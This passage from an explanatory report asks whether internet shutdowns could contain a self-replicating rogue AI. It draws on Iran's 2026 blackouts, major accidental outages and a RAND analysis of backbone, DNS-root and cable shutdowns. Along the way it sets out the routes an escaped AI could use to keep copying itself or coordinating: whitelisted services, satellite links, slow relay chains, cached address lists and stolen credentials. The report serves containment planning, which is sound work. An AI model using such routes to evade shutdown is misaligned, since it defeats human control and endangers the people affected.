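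The European Union would be even harder to cut off. It has 27 national regulators, and traffic from Warsaw to Paris passes no official checkpoint. The DE-CIX exchange in Frankfurt alone connects about a thousand networks, many of them foreign. A member state could order its own providers to disconnect customers, as Uganda did, because that requires no gateway. Isolating one member state from the others while keeping its internal network running would require network border controls that have never existed.

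Russia is the most useful case for judging whether a large country with many operators could build such a border later. A law in force since November 2019 requires operators to install filtering equipment that the state regulator can control remotely, and to take part in regular exercises. The communications ministry called the first national exercise, in December 2019, a success but published no measurements. Several Russian sites, including the national railway's, failed during another test one night in July 2023. In December 2024 the regulator cut off Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia from foreign services for about a day. Residents also lost some Russian services, and many VPNs stopped working.

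These tests suggest that a government doesn't need to route all traffic through one gateway if it installs a filter in every operator's network. But Russia needed a law, special equipment and several years to do this, and its longest public test of isolation covered only three small regions. In the 2023 and 2024 tests, domestic services that nobody meant to cut also failed, probably because they depended on something abroad. A Western government that started preparing only after an AI had escaped wouldn't have the equipment, so it would have to use the cruder methods, which are faster but allow few exceptions.

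A border cut would separate the copies of an AI inside the country from those outside, but the copies inside could still attack domestic targets, copy themselves and exchange messages over the domestic network. Iran's government did not have to worry about this problem. A border cut would help most if all the copies were on one side of the border. Of the shutdowns covered here, only those in Uganda, Afghanistan and, for about a week, Iran in January also cut most domestic traffic.

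### What got through

IODA sends small test messages, or pings, to about 4.2 million blocks of internet addresses around the world at least once every ten minutes. During the January shutdown, the response from Iran fell to about 3 percent. IODA says this remainder could be a measurement artifact, or could come from whitelisted users and government equipment at the border. The figure does not measure the share of Iranians who were online or the share of traffic that continued. Cloudflare, which does measure traffic, recorded less than 0.01 percent of earlier peaks on 9 January. In the second shutdown, estimated connectivity was about 4 percent at first and about 1 percent after a day.

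Most of the remaining traffic was deliberately allowed. Holders of unrestricted "white" SIM cards include officials, state media and loyalists. Filterwatch notes that outlets close to the security services posted on Telegram and X throughout the January blackout, and that a government adviser gave high-quality video interviews to foreign broadcasters. From 13 January, Madory saw traffic to TIC's network rise by day and fall by night, as human activity does. TIC's network is not normally a major destination, so this was probably whitelisted users connecting through an intermediary.

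Some of these people shared or sold their access, so the authorities cracked down in March. Any whitelist has this weakness. The gateway can check which line a packet came from, but it cannot easily distinguish the customer's own traffic from that of a neighbor borrowing the connection or a program running on the customer's machine.

Satellites bypassed the gateway. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has accepted connections from Iran since 2022 without an Iranian license. Activists and smugglers have brought in around 50,000 terminals, according to Aceto and colleagues, or roughly one for every 1,800 people. Owners shared them with neighbors, and Filterwatch says the terminals connected thousands of people in January. The authorities began jamming the signal heavily around 11 January. Some areas lost up to 80 percent of packets at times, while others had little or no disruption.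 A jammer has to be fairly close to the terminals it disrupts, so covering a country as large as Iran would take a great many jammers.

Iran has also tried to have Starlink's operator disable its terminals in the country. In November 2025 a board of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio frequencies, strongly urged Norway, which shares responsibility with the United States for Starlink's registration, to have the operator do this. The board has no power to enforce its decisions, and the service continued. On 4 October 2026, Iran's foreign ministry summoned the Norwegian ambassador. *Iran's War on Starlink Has Entered a New Phase* (Hakamian, 2026) presents the summons as part of a wider campaign against the service. Hakamian writes for the website of an Iranian opposition group, but Filterwatch's *From Quiet Price Hikes to Official Approval* (2026) also notes new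 official measures against satellite internet.

A few smaller channels exist. A phone with a foreign SIM card may reach a mast across a nearby border, within a few tens of kilometers at best. In Egypt in 2011, international phone calls still worked, so people with old modems dialed internet providers in Europe. Iran closed that route in January 2026 by blocking international calls, except during a couple of periods when it allowed some outgoing ones.

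Many Iranians installed apps that pass messages from phone to phone over Bluetooth. One of them, Noghteha, gained more than 72,000 downloads between 8 and 10 January. These apps work without any network, but they need other users nearby to relay messages, and a message leaves the country only if somebody carries a phone across the border or has a satellite terminal.

The ordinary tools for getting around censorship worked much less well in Iran in 2026 than in 2025. VPNs, the anonymity network Tor, and Psiphon (an app that tries many ways of disguising its traffic) all need a working path to a server abroad. In June 2025 they could usually find one, and millions of Iranians stayed partly connected. In January 2026 there were almost none. Aceto and colleagues conclude that whitelisting defeats practically every tool that depends on the local internet connection. Filterwatch heard of a few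 proxies with "minor successes". People shared the settings for these in places such as the comment sections of state-approved news sites.

The circumvention tools recovered as soon as the block loosened. Madory reports that Psiphon had more than four million daily users while traffic was returning in January, although Aceto and colleagues cite tests that still found it blocked after the shutdown. Both can be true, because Psiphon may work on some network paths even if a test fails on another. Iran later made circumvention harder. ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) reports that by early June, the VPNs many Iranians had relied on no longer worked or cost too much.

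### Enough for one program

Madory observes that no amount of circumvention technology can restore service to 90 million people. Iran's shutdowns achieved their purpose of stopping almost everyone from using the internet. To contain an AI, a shutdown would have to stop the last few connections as well, because the AI might need only one.

Suppose that Iran's cross-border internet traffic normally peaks at 1 terabit (1 trillion bits) per second, a modest figure equal to about 11 kilobits per second for each inhabitant. If 0.01 percent of that continued, 100 megabits per second would still cross the border, or about one bit per second for each inhabitant. A single program using all of that capacity would need less than three hours to copy the largest model that has replicated in Palisade's tests, which is 119 gigabytes.

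| Remaining connection | Assumed speed | Message of 1,000 bytes | Model of 119 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent of 1 terabit per second | 100 megabits per second | 0.00008 seconds | 2.6 hours |
| One Starlink terminal, sending | 20 megabits per second | 0.0004 seconds | 13 hours |
| The same terminal with 80 percent packet loss | 4 megabits per second | 0.002 seconds | 2.8 days |
| One dial-up telephone call | 56 kilobits per second | 0.14 seconds | 197 days |

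These times again assume ideal conditions. The third row also assumes that the program encodes its data so that the receiver can reconstruct missing packets, a standard technique. Jamming that makes a video call impossible would do little to stop short messages. If four out of five packets are lost at random, a program that sends the same packet 20 times has about a 99 percent chance that at least one arrives. In practice jamming comes in bursts, so the program would need to spread its attempts over minutes or hours.

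Software also tolerates bad connections better than people do. In the first days of January, while the authorities were degrading the network but had not shut it down, the web traffic from Iran that Cloudflare attributes to humans fell to about 35 percent of its maximum, and the share from bots rose. Aceto and colleagues suggest that unreliable connections led frustrated people to give up but affected automated traffic much less.

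Bitcoin activity in Iran also appears to have recovered most of its usual volume during the second shutdown, if the data are roughly right, while nearly everyone was cut off from the global internet. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that activity was at roughly 20 percent of its usual level when the shutdown began and above 75 percent by the end, although internet traffic as a whole stayed below 1 percent until late May. A Bitcoin payment takes only a few hundred bytes, so it needs very little of the remaining capacity. The data do not show who was active, and it may have been mostly exchanges or other businesses with approved access.

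Iran's whitelist of late January would have helped a rogue AI. It included GitHub and Gmail, and any site where users can post and read text can carry messages between copies of an AI. GitHub also hosts large amounts of software. Iran approved these services because businesses need them, and a Western government would face the same pressure. It could choose a much shorter list, but every hospital system or payment service on it would be another possible channel.

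An AI would still have to reach one of these openings. In January, a copy on a server in Isfahan could not have used a Starlink dish in Tehran while the domestic network between them was down. During the second shutdown it might have been able to, because the NIN was working. A single dish or whitelisted computer connected to the NIN could in principle have relayed messages for every copy in the country. Whether the domestic network is working may therefore matter more than how many openings there are. The copies would also need to have agreed in advance where to look for messages, or be able to work it out independently.

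An AI would have some advantages over the Iranians who shared their access. It could break into a machine already on the whitelist, much as the agents in July 2026 used stolen credentials at Hugging Face. It would also be harder to notice if it sent only a few kilobytes an hour, which would not stand out in an official's normal traffic. A SIM card that serves a whole apartment building carries far more data than one official would use, which may be how the authorities spotted some of the sharing in March. But an AI cannot smuggle a satellite dish over the mountains without human help.

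Some of the connections that stayed open in Iran would also be easier for other governments to close. SpaceX kept Starlink running there against the Iranian government's wishes. If the United States declared an emergency, SpaceX could disable the terminals in a given area itself, so the government would not need jammers or a complaint to the United Nations. Foreign SIM cards and telephone modems would take more effort to block, but they carry too little data to move a large model quickly.

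Iran's government justified its wartime shutdowns partly as a defense against cyberattacks, which makes them the nearest precedent for cutting a country off to keep hostile software out. The evidence on whether this worked is poor. On 18 May 2026 the communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, said that around 500 communications sites had been attacked during the war without much disruption to daily life. Filterwatch takes him to mean cyberattacks and asks how they could have continued during a shutdown, but he may have meant the bombing of Iranian infrastructure. If he did mean cyberattacks, the attackers either used one of the channels that stayed open or were already inside the network when the shutdown began.

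## What large accidental outages show

Iran could isolate itself because one state company carries nearly all its international traffic. No Western government has such a gateway, but some private companies run networks so large and centrally managed that a single mistake has cut off millions of people. These accidents show how quickly a large network can fail, how much traffic continues on other networks and how long repairs take. The companies and their regulators have published accounts of several of these outages, some timed to the minute.

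### Failure within minutes

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers ran a command during routine maintenance to assess the capacity of the company's backbone, the private fiber network that links its data centers. According to Facebook (2021), the command took down every connection in the backbone, and a bug kept the tool that checks such commands from blocking it. Facebook's DNS servers are in smaller facilities and withdraw their own routes if they can't reach a data center, because that normally means the facility has a bad connection. This time none of them could reach one, so they all withdrew their routes, and nobody could find them even though they were still running.

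*Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* (Martinho and Strickx) dates the first burst of routing changes to about 15:40 UTC. Ten minutes later, the name facebook.com had stopped working. Some of Facebook's other addresses stayed in global routing tables, but a program that had stored them would still have failed because the data centers were offline. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down for nearly six hours. *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026) cites a Reuters figure of 3.5 billion users, and none of the big outages of 2026 appears to have affected as many people.

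Rogers, a Canadian telecom company, ran its mobile, home and business services over a single core network, which it was upgrading in seven phases. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report for Canada's telecom regulator, traces the outage of 8 July 2022 to the sixth phase. At 4:43 a.m. staff deleted a filter that limited how many routes one layer of routers passed to the core. The core routers then received more routes than their memory could hold, began failing within two minutes, and could no longer process traffic by 4:58. Rogers had first rated the upgrade as high risk, but its risk algorithm lowered the rating after the earlier phases went well, so nobody had to test the change in a laboratory.

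A flood of routing changes also brought down Optus, an Australian operator, on 8 November 2023. Optus lost all its internet, mobile and landline services at 4:05 a.m., according to *Chapter 2* of an Australian Senate committee's report. The outage affected an estimated 10.2 million customers, plus 400,000 businesses, according to Information Age.

On 13 November 2026, the same kind of failure grounded flights across the United States. At about 3:30 p.m., 17 of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) 22 en route control centers became unstable (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the FAA's network, traced the disruption to two incompatible types of router. A recent switch from copper to fiber made the problem worse, and messages flooded the network. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made one of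 the devices involved, says the device worked exactly as configured (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*).

Cloud companies have had similar failures in the software that distributes their settings. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses several copies of one program to keep its DNS records up to date. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two of these copies interfered with each other in Virginia late on 19 October 2025. One was running late and overwrote a new record with an old one. The other then deleted the old record as outdated. This left DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, without an address, and new connections to it failed immediately.

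A month later, on 18 November, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare doubled the size of a file used to recognize bots. Cloudflare sends a new version of this file to every machine in its network every few minutes. The larger file exceeded a limit in the software that handles customers' traffic, and the software crashed. The trouble started 15 to 23 minutes after the database change, since Cloudflare (2025) gives the start time as both 11:20 and 11:28 UTC.

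These failures happened quickly because each company had central control over its network and could change all of it, or a vital part, at once. A company that wanted to disconnect itself could therefore probably do so within about fifteen minutes of someone entering the command. In Palisade's tests, a single attempt by a model to copy itself to another server took 30 to 60 minutes, so an AI that detected such a shutdown only when it began might not have time to copy itself elsewhere.

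But none of these companies chose which customers to cut off. A deliberate shutdown would need finer controls, and some companies are building them. After its outage, Cloudflare planned more "global kill switches" for individual features. An intruder could also use central control. Johnny Young, a security expert, told Communications of the ACM that, if Facebook's account is accurate, a hacker inside its network could have taken all of it down with one command. A rogue AI with the same access could cut off the engineers looking for it.

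### Traffic around the gap

On 30 August 2020, CenturyLink lost most of its network because of a faulty rule in Flowspec, an extension of BGP that operators use to send filtering rules to all their routers at once, usually to block an attack. CenturyLink, which had bought the backbone operator Level 3, was one of the largest Tier 1 networks, which can reach the whole internet without paying another network to carry their traffic. Qrator's *(Yet another one) CenturyLink BGP incident and the blinking Internet* quotes the company's explanation that an "offending flowspec announcement" interfered with BGP.

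Prince (2020), Cloudflare's chief executive, suggests in *August 30th 2020* that the trouble may have lasted because each router received the rule, dropped its BGP connections and so lost the rule, then reconnected and received it again. He was guessing at the details, but such a loop would fit the volume of BGP messages across the internet, which rose from at most 2 megabytes every 15 minutes to more than 26 and stayed high throughout.

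Cloudflare connected to CenturyLink in 48 cities. Its software began moving traffic to other backbones within seconds, and Cloudflare had stopped using CenturyLink in all 48 cities within eight minutes. The number of failed requests halved at once and then fell to about a quarter of its peak. Cloudflare could not prevent most of the remaining failures. Some websites had no other provider, and others had withdrawn their routes but CenturyLink kept advertising them, so packets still went into a network that could not deliver them. Several other Tier 1 networks eventually disconnected from CenturyLink, apparently at CenturyLink's request.

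When CenturyLink's network failed, Cloudflare saw global traffic fall by 3.5 percent, nearly all of it from CenturyLink's own internet customers in the United States. Losing one of the world's largest backbones thus barely reduced traffic elsewhere. A rogue AI would have been offline for more than four hours if its server relied on CenturyLink alone, but for a few minutes at most if the server had a second provider.

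The stale routes also matter for a deliberate shutdown because they caught traffic that a clean withdrawal would have sent along another path. Iran left its routes in place on purpose in June 2025. To contain a rogue AI, an operator in the middle of a route would probably do better to leave stale routes in place, as CenturyLink did by accident, than to withdraw them, although this would also trap more innocent traffic.

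Phones had a similar problem. A phone that can't find its own network is supposed to use another company's for emergency calls. But Rogers' masts stayed on after its core network failed, so most phones stayed connected to them instead of switching. Some newer phones did switch, and a few calls got through on older 2G and 3G equipment when the core came up intermittently. Most mobile devices on Optus also failed to move to another carrier. *Optus pays $12 million penalty for Triple Zero outage* (2024), from Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, found that 2,145 people could not reach emergency services and that Optus failed to make 369 required welfare checks on people who had tried to call.

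Even a much smaller outage can be deadly. In September 2025 a faulty firewall upgrade at Optus blocked emergency calls for almost 14 hours. ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage* reports that 605 people tried to call and that the failure has been linked to two deaths. If a government ever ordered mobile networks to close, switching one operator's masts off completely would be better than leaving them on without a working core network, but only if another operator were still running.

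An outage can also affect people who are not the company's customers. The Canadian payment network Interac relied on Rogers alone, according to a message on the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2024), so it failed nationwide when Rogers did. Even people who banked and phoned with other companies could not use Interac.

The AWS failure had a similar reach. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use those instead. But users of Redshift, another AWS database, couldn't log in with their usual credentials in any region, because Redshift checked those credentials through a system in Virginia. Servers already running in Virginia stayed up, but attempts to start new ones failed for hours. A copy of an AI on a rented server there would have kept running. It could not have rented another server there until the next morning, but it could have tried a different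 region.

Moving traffic away from a failure can also spread the failure. On 12 November 2026, a hidden defect in Windows froze the gateway servers of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Microsoft (2026) blames three simultaneous conditions: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North America was at its daily peak. When servers froze, the system automatically sent their traffic to others. In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software company Honeycomb, compares such failures to a broken traffic light that sends drivers into side streets until the whole area is jammed. Cloudflare avoided the problem in 2020 because its software checked how much spare capacity other networks had before shifting traffic to them.

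EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) reports that most Exchange Online users lost access to their mailboxes. The software fix involved had caused no trouble for more than three months, so the effects of a central change can be delayed. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, puts the number of people affected at hundreds of thousands "if not more", which is surely far too low if most users lost access. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies most likely to have to stop a rogue AI, were among the customers affected. They depended on the same email service as the police departments and governments they would have to warn.

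### Repairing a network without using it

Facebook's engineers had broken the network they normally use to reach their data centers. Their backup access was also down, and many of their diagnostic tools didn't work without DNS. Data Center Dynamics adds that employees were locked out of their offices. The company had to send engineers to the data centers, where security slowed them down because the buildings are hard to enter and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access. Facebook still thinks this security is worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

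Rogers had the same problem for longer. Its management network, which engineers use to inspect and repair routers, ran over the core network that had failed, and its operations center had no backup connection from another company. Many employees couldn't phone each other because their phones were on Rogers, so the company sent SIM cards from competing operators to its sites. Engineers had no error logs at first, and they had made several changes that night, so they didn't know which one to undo. They took about 14 hours to find the cause and roughly another 12 to restore service. Rogers told the emergency-call networks about the outage almost four hours after it began.

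The usual remedy is a separate management network with its own connection to the outside. Rogers built one after its outage, with backup links from other providers, and the Canadian regulator accepts that the company has fixed the cause of the outage (CRTC, *Telecom*, 2024). But those backup links would be useless if the government had shut down the other providers too. In a national shutdown, engineers would need satellite connections, private lines or radios that the order did not cover. Xona Partners recommend low-orbit satellites for remote sites. Engineers would also have to keep the AI from reaching any such link, since it would lead directly to the routers being used to contain the AI.

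Restarting takes time even when engineers know the cause and can reach the equipment. AWS identified the faulty DNS record within 50 minutes and had restored it after 2 hours and 37 minutes. By then, the system that manages its physical servers had lost track of many of them. It tried to register them all again, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, so they limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the system. Other backlogs followed, and full recovery came almost 12 hours after engineers repaired the original fault.

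Facebook feared a similar surge. Power use at individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have damaged anything from electrical systems to caches. The company restored its services gradually, as it had practiced in drills, though it had never rehearsed losing the whole backbone. Rogers limited how fast phones could reconnect. While Facebook was still down, repeated attempts by apps and people to reach it sent DNS resolvers around the world 30 times the usual number of queries.

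Even withdrawn routes can take hours to restore. In February 2026, a Cloudflare cleanup program treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' IP addresses. The outage lasted six hours, according to Haranas.

The times below start from the triggering change where the operator has published it.

| Outage | Time to fail | Time to recover | Reported effect |
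|---|---|---|---|
| CenturyLink, August 2020 | Not published | 4.5 to 5.5 hours | 3.5 percent of global traffic |
| Facebook, October 2021 | 10 minutes | Nearly 6 hours | 3.5 billion users |
| Rogers, July 2022 | 2 to 15 minutes | 26 hours | More than 12 million customers |
| Optus, November 2023 | Not published | 12 hours | 10.2 million customers |
| AWS, October 2025 | Immediate | 14.5 hours | No count published |
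| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 15 to 23 minutes | 3 hours for most traffic, nearly 6 for all | No count published |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | More than three months after the software change | About 24 hours | Most Exchange Online users |
| FAA, November 2026 | Not published | Just under 5 hours | 1.5 million passengers |

Medina and Kesavan's *CenturyLink / Level 3 Outage Analysis* gives the longer figure for CenturyLink because it counts the time until the last effects disappeared. The FAA's network was back the same evening, but more than 18,000 flights were disrupted over three days because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026). The people who depend on a network can take much longer to recover than the network does.

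Rogers, where repair depended on the failed network, took the longest to recover. Microsoft took nearly as long, and AWS took more than twice as long as Facebook even though AWS engineers could still reach their systems. Loss of access is therefore only one cause of slow recovery. A large system that has stopped may also need to restart in a particular order, which its operators may never have practiced.

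Engineers also lost time because they could not tell an accident from an attack. Cloudflare's network kept failing and recovering because the program that produced the file sometimes made a good version and sometimes a bad one. Its status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down at the same time, and staff suspected a huge attack. At Rogers, the chief technology officer warned the other big Canadian operators about possible cyberattacks an hour after the core failed. Optus turned to the root cause only after it had largely restored the network, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 3*.

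In November 2026, Microsoft, the FAA, the bank JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines all had failures within a few days, and many Americans suspected rogue AI agents. Walker found no evidence of hacking. The monitoring site Downdetector received nearly 6 million problem reports in a week, the most in a year, although it had counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the usual five. Officials with the power to order a shutdown could easily have mistaken that week for the start of an attack, and they might also dismiss the first hours of a real attack as another bad update.

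### Accidents without an adversary

During these outages, nobody was trying to keep traffic flowing against the operator's wishes. Facebook's users opened Signal or Twitter and waited. Some emergency calls got through during the Rogers outage, which suggests that a program inside the network that kept trying might have sent out a few kilobytes when the core briefly came back, but nobody measured this. A closer test came in March 2026, when drone strikes damaged several AWS data centers in the Middle East and customers moved their work to Amazon's facilities elsewhere. An AI that controlled a customer's account could do the same, as long as it acted before the account was closed or kept a copy outside the region.

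Each outage was also confined to one company's systems. Cloudflare could send traffic around CenturyLink through Cogent, NTT and other networks, and Rogers could borrow SIM cards from competitors whose networks still worked. An order that covered every operator in a country would remove those alternatives. It would probably stop a larger share of traffic than any of these accidents did, and repairs would be harder.

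Preparation could make deliberate shutdowns easier. Rogers and Optus failed before dawn without warning, whereas an operator carrying out an order could save its settings, keep the management network running and tell hospitals what was about to happen. These preparations would take time, which the AI might use to escape. The outages also provide little evidence about long shutdowns, because every company was trying to reconnect from the first minute and the slowest took 26 hours. A containment shutdown might have to last for weeks, until someone had found the AI's remaining copies.

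## Whether the whole internet could be shut down

Cutting off one country or one company leaves the rest of the internet running, so it would not contain an AI with working copies on several continents. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. Skeptics reply that the agents in this year's incidents were working toward goals that people had set. Even if they were, an agent that pursues its assigned task too hard could spread across the same machines.

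In October, Anthropic warned that a rogue AI on hijacked devices would have "no centralised point to shut off", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), which also quotes an expert who saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". The internet has no central shutoff point either. Vermeer's RAND paper examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an AI had spread worldwide and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and the US government. It compares an internet shutdown with two other options, an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space and software that fights the AI, and leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data center.

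Vermeer describes three ways to shut down the internet, and governments could combine them. The backbone networks could withdraw their routes, the root DNS servers could stop answering, or people could disconnect exchange points and submarine cables.

### Withdrawing the backbone's routes

The Tier 1 networks own much of the internet's long-distance core. Vermeer expects that nearly the whole internet would become unreachable if they all simultaneously withdrew every route they announce. They could prolong the outage by also rejecting all new routes and ignoring their neighbors' withdrawals, much as CenturyLink did by accident in 2020.

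Shutting down the internet through the Tier 1 networks would work only if the US government could take control of nearly all of them at once, the networks could then stop routing quickly, and the AI could not build fast replacement routes through smaller networks. Stopping quickly is probably the easiest condition to meet, since Facebook and Rogers each accidentally took down their own networks within about fifteen minutes.

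Control is much harder to get. Nobody publishes an official list of Tier 1 networks, although a ranking by number of customers would show which ones matter most. Vermeer thinks most are outside the United States. Sweden's Arelion, Japan's NTT and India's Tata Communications usually count as Tier 1. American officials would need foreign governments to issue the same order at about the same time, and any network that stayed up would attract traffic that the others had dropped. Vermeer adds that monitoring systems would detect such a large change and might automatically reverse it or filter it out. Engineers carrying out an order could disable only their own company's systems.

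The assumption about replacement routes looks weakest, and Vermeer doubts it too. He says that all of the internet's roughly 200,000 ASes would have to withdraw their routes to make it entirely unreachable, but that number is far too high. A routing report posted on 17 October 2026 to a mailing list of RIPE, the European address registry, counted 79,532 ASes, of which 11,176 carried traffic for others. Fewer networks would have to withdraw their routes than he says, but a full shutdown is no more realistic, because more than 11,000 networks could still pass traffic along if the Tier 1 networks stopped.

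Vermeer's claim that nearly the whole internet would become unreachable is probably too strong, because many networks also connect directly, without a Tier 1 network between them. If the server in Virginia belonged to a large cloud company with its own transatlantic capacity and a direct connection to the Cologne firm's provider in Frankfurt, the file could arrive without crossing a Tier 1 network. Small networks that buy all their long-distance service from Tier 1 companies would lose most of their connections, but the largest cloud and content companies would keep many of theirs.

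An AI with copies in many networks might not need to reconfigure any routers, because each copy could relay messages to the next one it could reach. Vermeer assumes only that the AI cannot build *high-bandwidth* routes. Without them, it could not copy a large model over long distances, but it could still send short messages through a slow chain of relays. Withdrawing the backbone's routes would therefore do more to prevent replication than to prevent coordination.

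Vermeer also considers whether the government could use the systems that secure routing instead of controlling each Tier 1 network. Five regional registries certify which network may announce which addresses. Under BGPsec, an extension of BGP, networks check certificates along the whole path, so revoking a network's certificate could cut that network off from the internet. *Internet Kill Switches Demystified* (Rothenberger, Asoni and colleagues, 2017), Vermeer's main source here, estimates that recovering from this could take up to 48 hours.

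But Rothenberger and colleagues assumed that every network used BGPsec and could not fall back on ordinary BGP, and very few networks use BGPsec. In an informal 2022 survey that Vermeer cites, only 15 percent of respondents had reviewed or tested an early version. A simpler kind of certificate, which covers only the origin of a route, is much more widely used. Its share of IPv4 address blocks rose from about 6 percent in 2017 to 55 percent in the RIPE report. The other 45 percent are still in the routing table without a valid certificate, and nearly all of them have no certificate at all. Taking certificates away would therefore not disconnect most networks today.

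### Switching off the DNS root

Vermeer considers the DNS root more manageable. Nine of the 12 organizations that run the 13 root servers are based in the United States, including three federal bodies (NASA, the Defense Department and the Army Research Laboratory). The others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. The plan assumes that the United States could take control of all 12 operators at once, that stored copies of the root's data would not keep domain names working, and that the AI needs those names to find other computers.

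Nearly all the operators would have to comply. A resolver that gets no answer from one root server tries another, so a few holdouts could keep the system working if their machines could handle the extra load. If each of the 12 operators independently had a 90 percent chance of complying in time, the chance that all of them complied would be only 28 percent. In their *FAQ*, the operators commit to answering everyone and warn that they may politely decline or ignore requests to block a country or a domain. A lawful order would be harder to ignore, but it would apply to only one operator. Jeff Osborn, president of ISC, which runs one of the root servers, says in APNIC's *The DNS root server system gets surprisingly few queries* (2025) that a court injunction against one operator has no operational effect on the others.

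Even a complete shutdown of the root servers would take effect slowly, because only about one lookup in 5,000 needs one. Vermeer's estimate that most lookups would fail after about a day appears to come from a 2007 blog post by the monitoring company Pingdom, which also predicted a significant number of failures within an hour. The root operators say resolvers can keep the root's data for up to two days.

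If every busy resolver fetches the entry for ".com" from the root, keeps it for exactly 48 hours and then fetches it again, the stored entries will be anywhere from zero to 48 hours old when the root servers stop. About 2 percent of resolvers would lose ".com" in the first hour, half within a day and the rest by the end of the second day. Resolvers that check the DNS's cryptographic signatures would fail sooner, because some of the records they need last only 24 hours, according to Rothenberger and colleagues. One day is therefore a reasonable estimate, even though the source is old, but the prediction for the first hour is too pessimistic.

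Some resolvers would keep working much longer. The root servers all provide the same short file, the root zone, which lists about 1,450 top-level domains such as ".com" and ".nl" with the addresses of their servers. Several root servers let anyone download the whole file, and a contributor to the NANOG mailing list described downloading it as the best practice for resolvers in May 2026. A resolver with its own copy doesn't need the root servers until the copy expires. *Doomsday and the DNS resolution* (Bhatia, 2020) found an expiry time of seven days, which an administrator could choose to ignore in an emergency.

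Losing DNS would harm people more than it would harm a capable AI. Vermeer describes DNS as the solution to a human problem. People remember names rather than numbers, and their browsers, email programs and banking apps look up names too. Programmers could rewrite these programs to use numerical addresses, but doing so for every hospital and bank would take far too long. An AI that can write software could make this change to its own programs, and its copies could exchange lists of working addresses, as computers in the Bitcoin network already do.

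The caches would expire slowly, so the AI would have about a day to save the addresses it needed. A list of all 350 million registered domain names, at 50 bytes each, would take only 17.5 gigabytes, about a seventh of the size of the largest model that has copied itself in Palisade's tests. The list would gradually go out of date, because cloud companies often move services to new addresses. This would cause some trouble for an AI that depended on other companies' services, but very little for one that only needed to reach its own copies.

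### Disconnecting exchanges and cables

No program can send data through a disconnected cable, but physical disconnection also takes the most work. The Internet Society counts more than 1,500 exchange points, and there are also about 600 submarine cables. Vermeer estimates that thousands of people would have to disconnect equipment at hundreds of sites, and that nearly every country would have to agree to it. He calls a complete physical disconnection impossible on any useful timescale. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU Tandon's *What would it take to shut down the entire internet?*, compares shutting down the internet to closing all the roads in the world.

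Vermeer therefore considers closing only the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the most important groups of cables, which he thinks would probably disrupt a large majority of internet traffic. The only traffic share he gives for any exchange site is a 2016 estimate that 50 to 70 percent of all internet traffic passed through data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia.

That estimate is almost certainly wrong. Stronge (2019), the research chief of the telecom data company TeleGeography, checked the popular 70 percent version in *Does 70% of the World's Internet Traffic Flow Through Virginia?* He found that 23 percent of the world's international internet capacity connected to the United States, and that the Washington area, which includes Loudoun County, had about 9 percent of that share, or about 2 percent of the world total. The 2 percent figure can't replace the 70 percent one, because it measures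 capacity rather than traffic and leaves out traffic within countries. But Stronge also found that northern Virginia had 9 percent of American data centers, and no measure he tried came close to 70 percent.

Stronge later told Cardinal News that the case against the figure had become stronger, because the United States' share of international bandwidth use had fallen from 30 percent in 2019 to 25 percent by 2024. Nobody seems to know where the figure came from. A message on an internet history mailing list, *Ingrid Burrington on North Virginia*, points to the county's marketing materials, and Stronge guesses it might have been true in the 1990s.

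Northern Virginia still matters because it has about 13 percent of the world's data center capacity, according to a report by the state legislature's research staff that Cardinal News cites. An AI might well be running there, but most of the world's traffic does not have to pass through the area. Closing its exchanges and data centers would take down many services, as the AWS failure did, but the rest of the world's networks would stay connected to each other.

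Without the Loudoun figure, Vermeer has little evidence that closing 10 or 20 exchanges would stop most traffic, and he lists several reasons why it might not. A large exchange can have many separate facilities, so closing one building may not be enough. The private links that bypass the exchanges would also stay up. Companies don't have to publish these links, so officials would have to ask each company what it has.

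Disabling every submarine cable would divide the internet into a few large pieces. Europe, Asia and Africa, where most people live, are joined by land, so a copy of the AI in Cologne could still reach one in Shanghai. The Americas, Australia and many islands would lose their fast connections to other continents but keep their internal networks. Copies could keep spreading within each continent.

Satellites could still carry messages between the pieces, and even models, though more slowly. The United States could have Starlink switched off, but closing satellite services run from China and other countries would require their governments' cooperation. Vermeer notes that the private links on land would remain even if every satellite operator agreed to shut down.

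### Why a shutdown would not remove the AI

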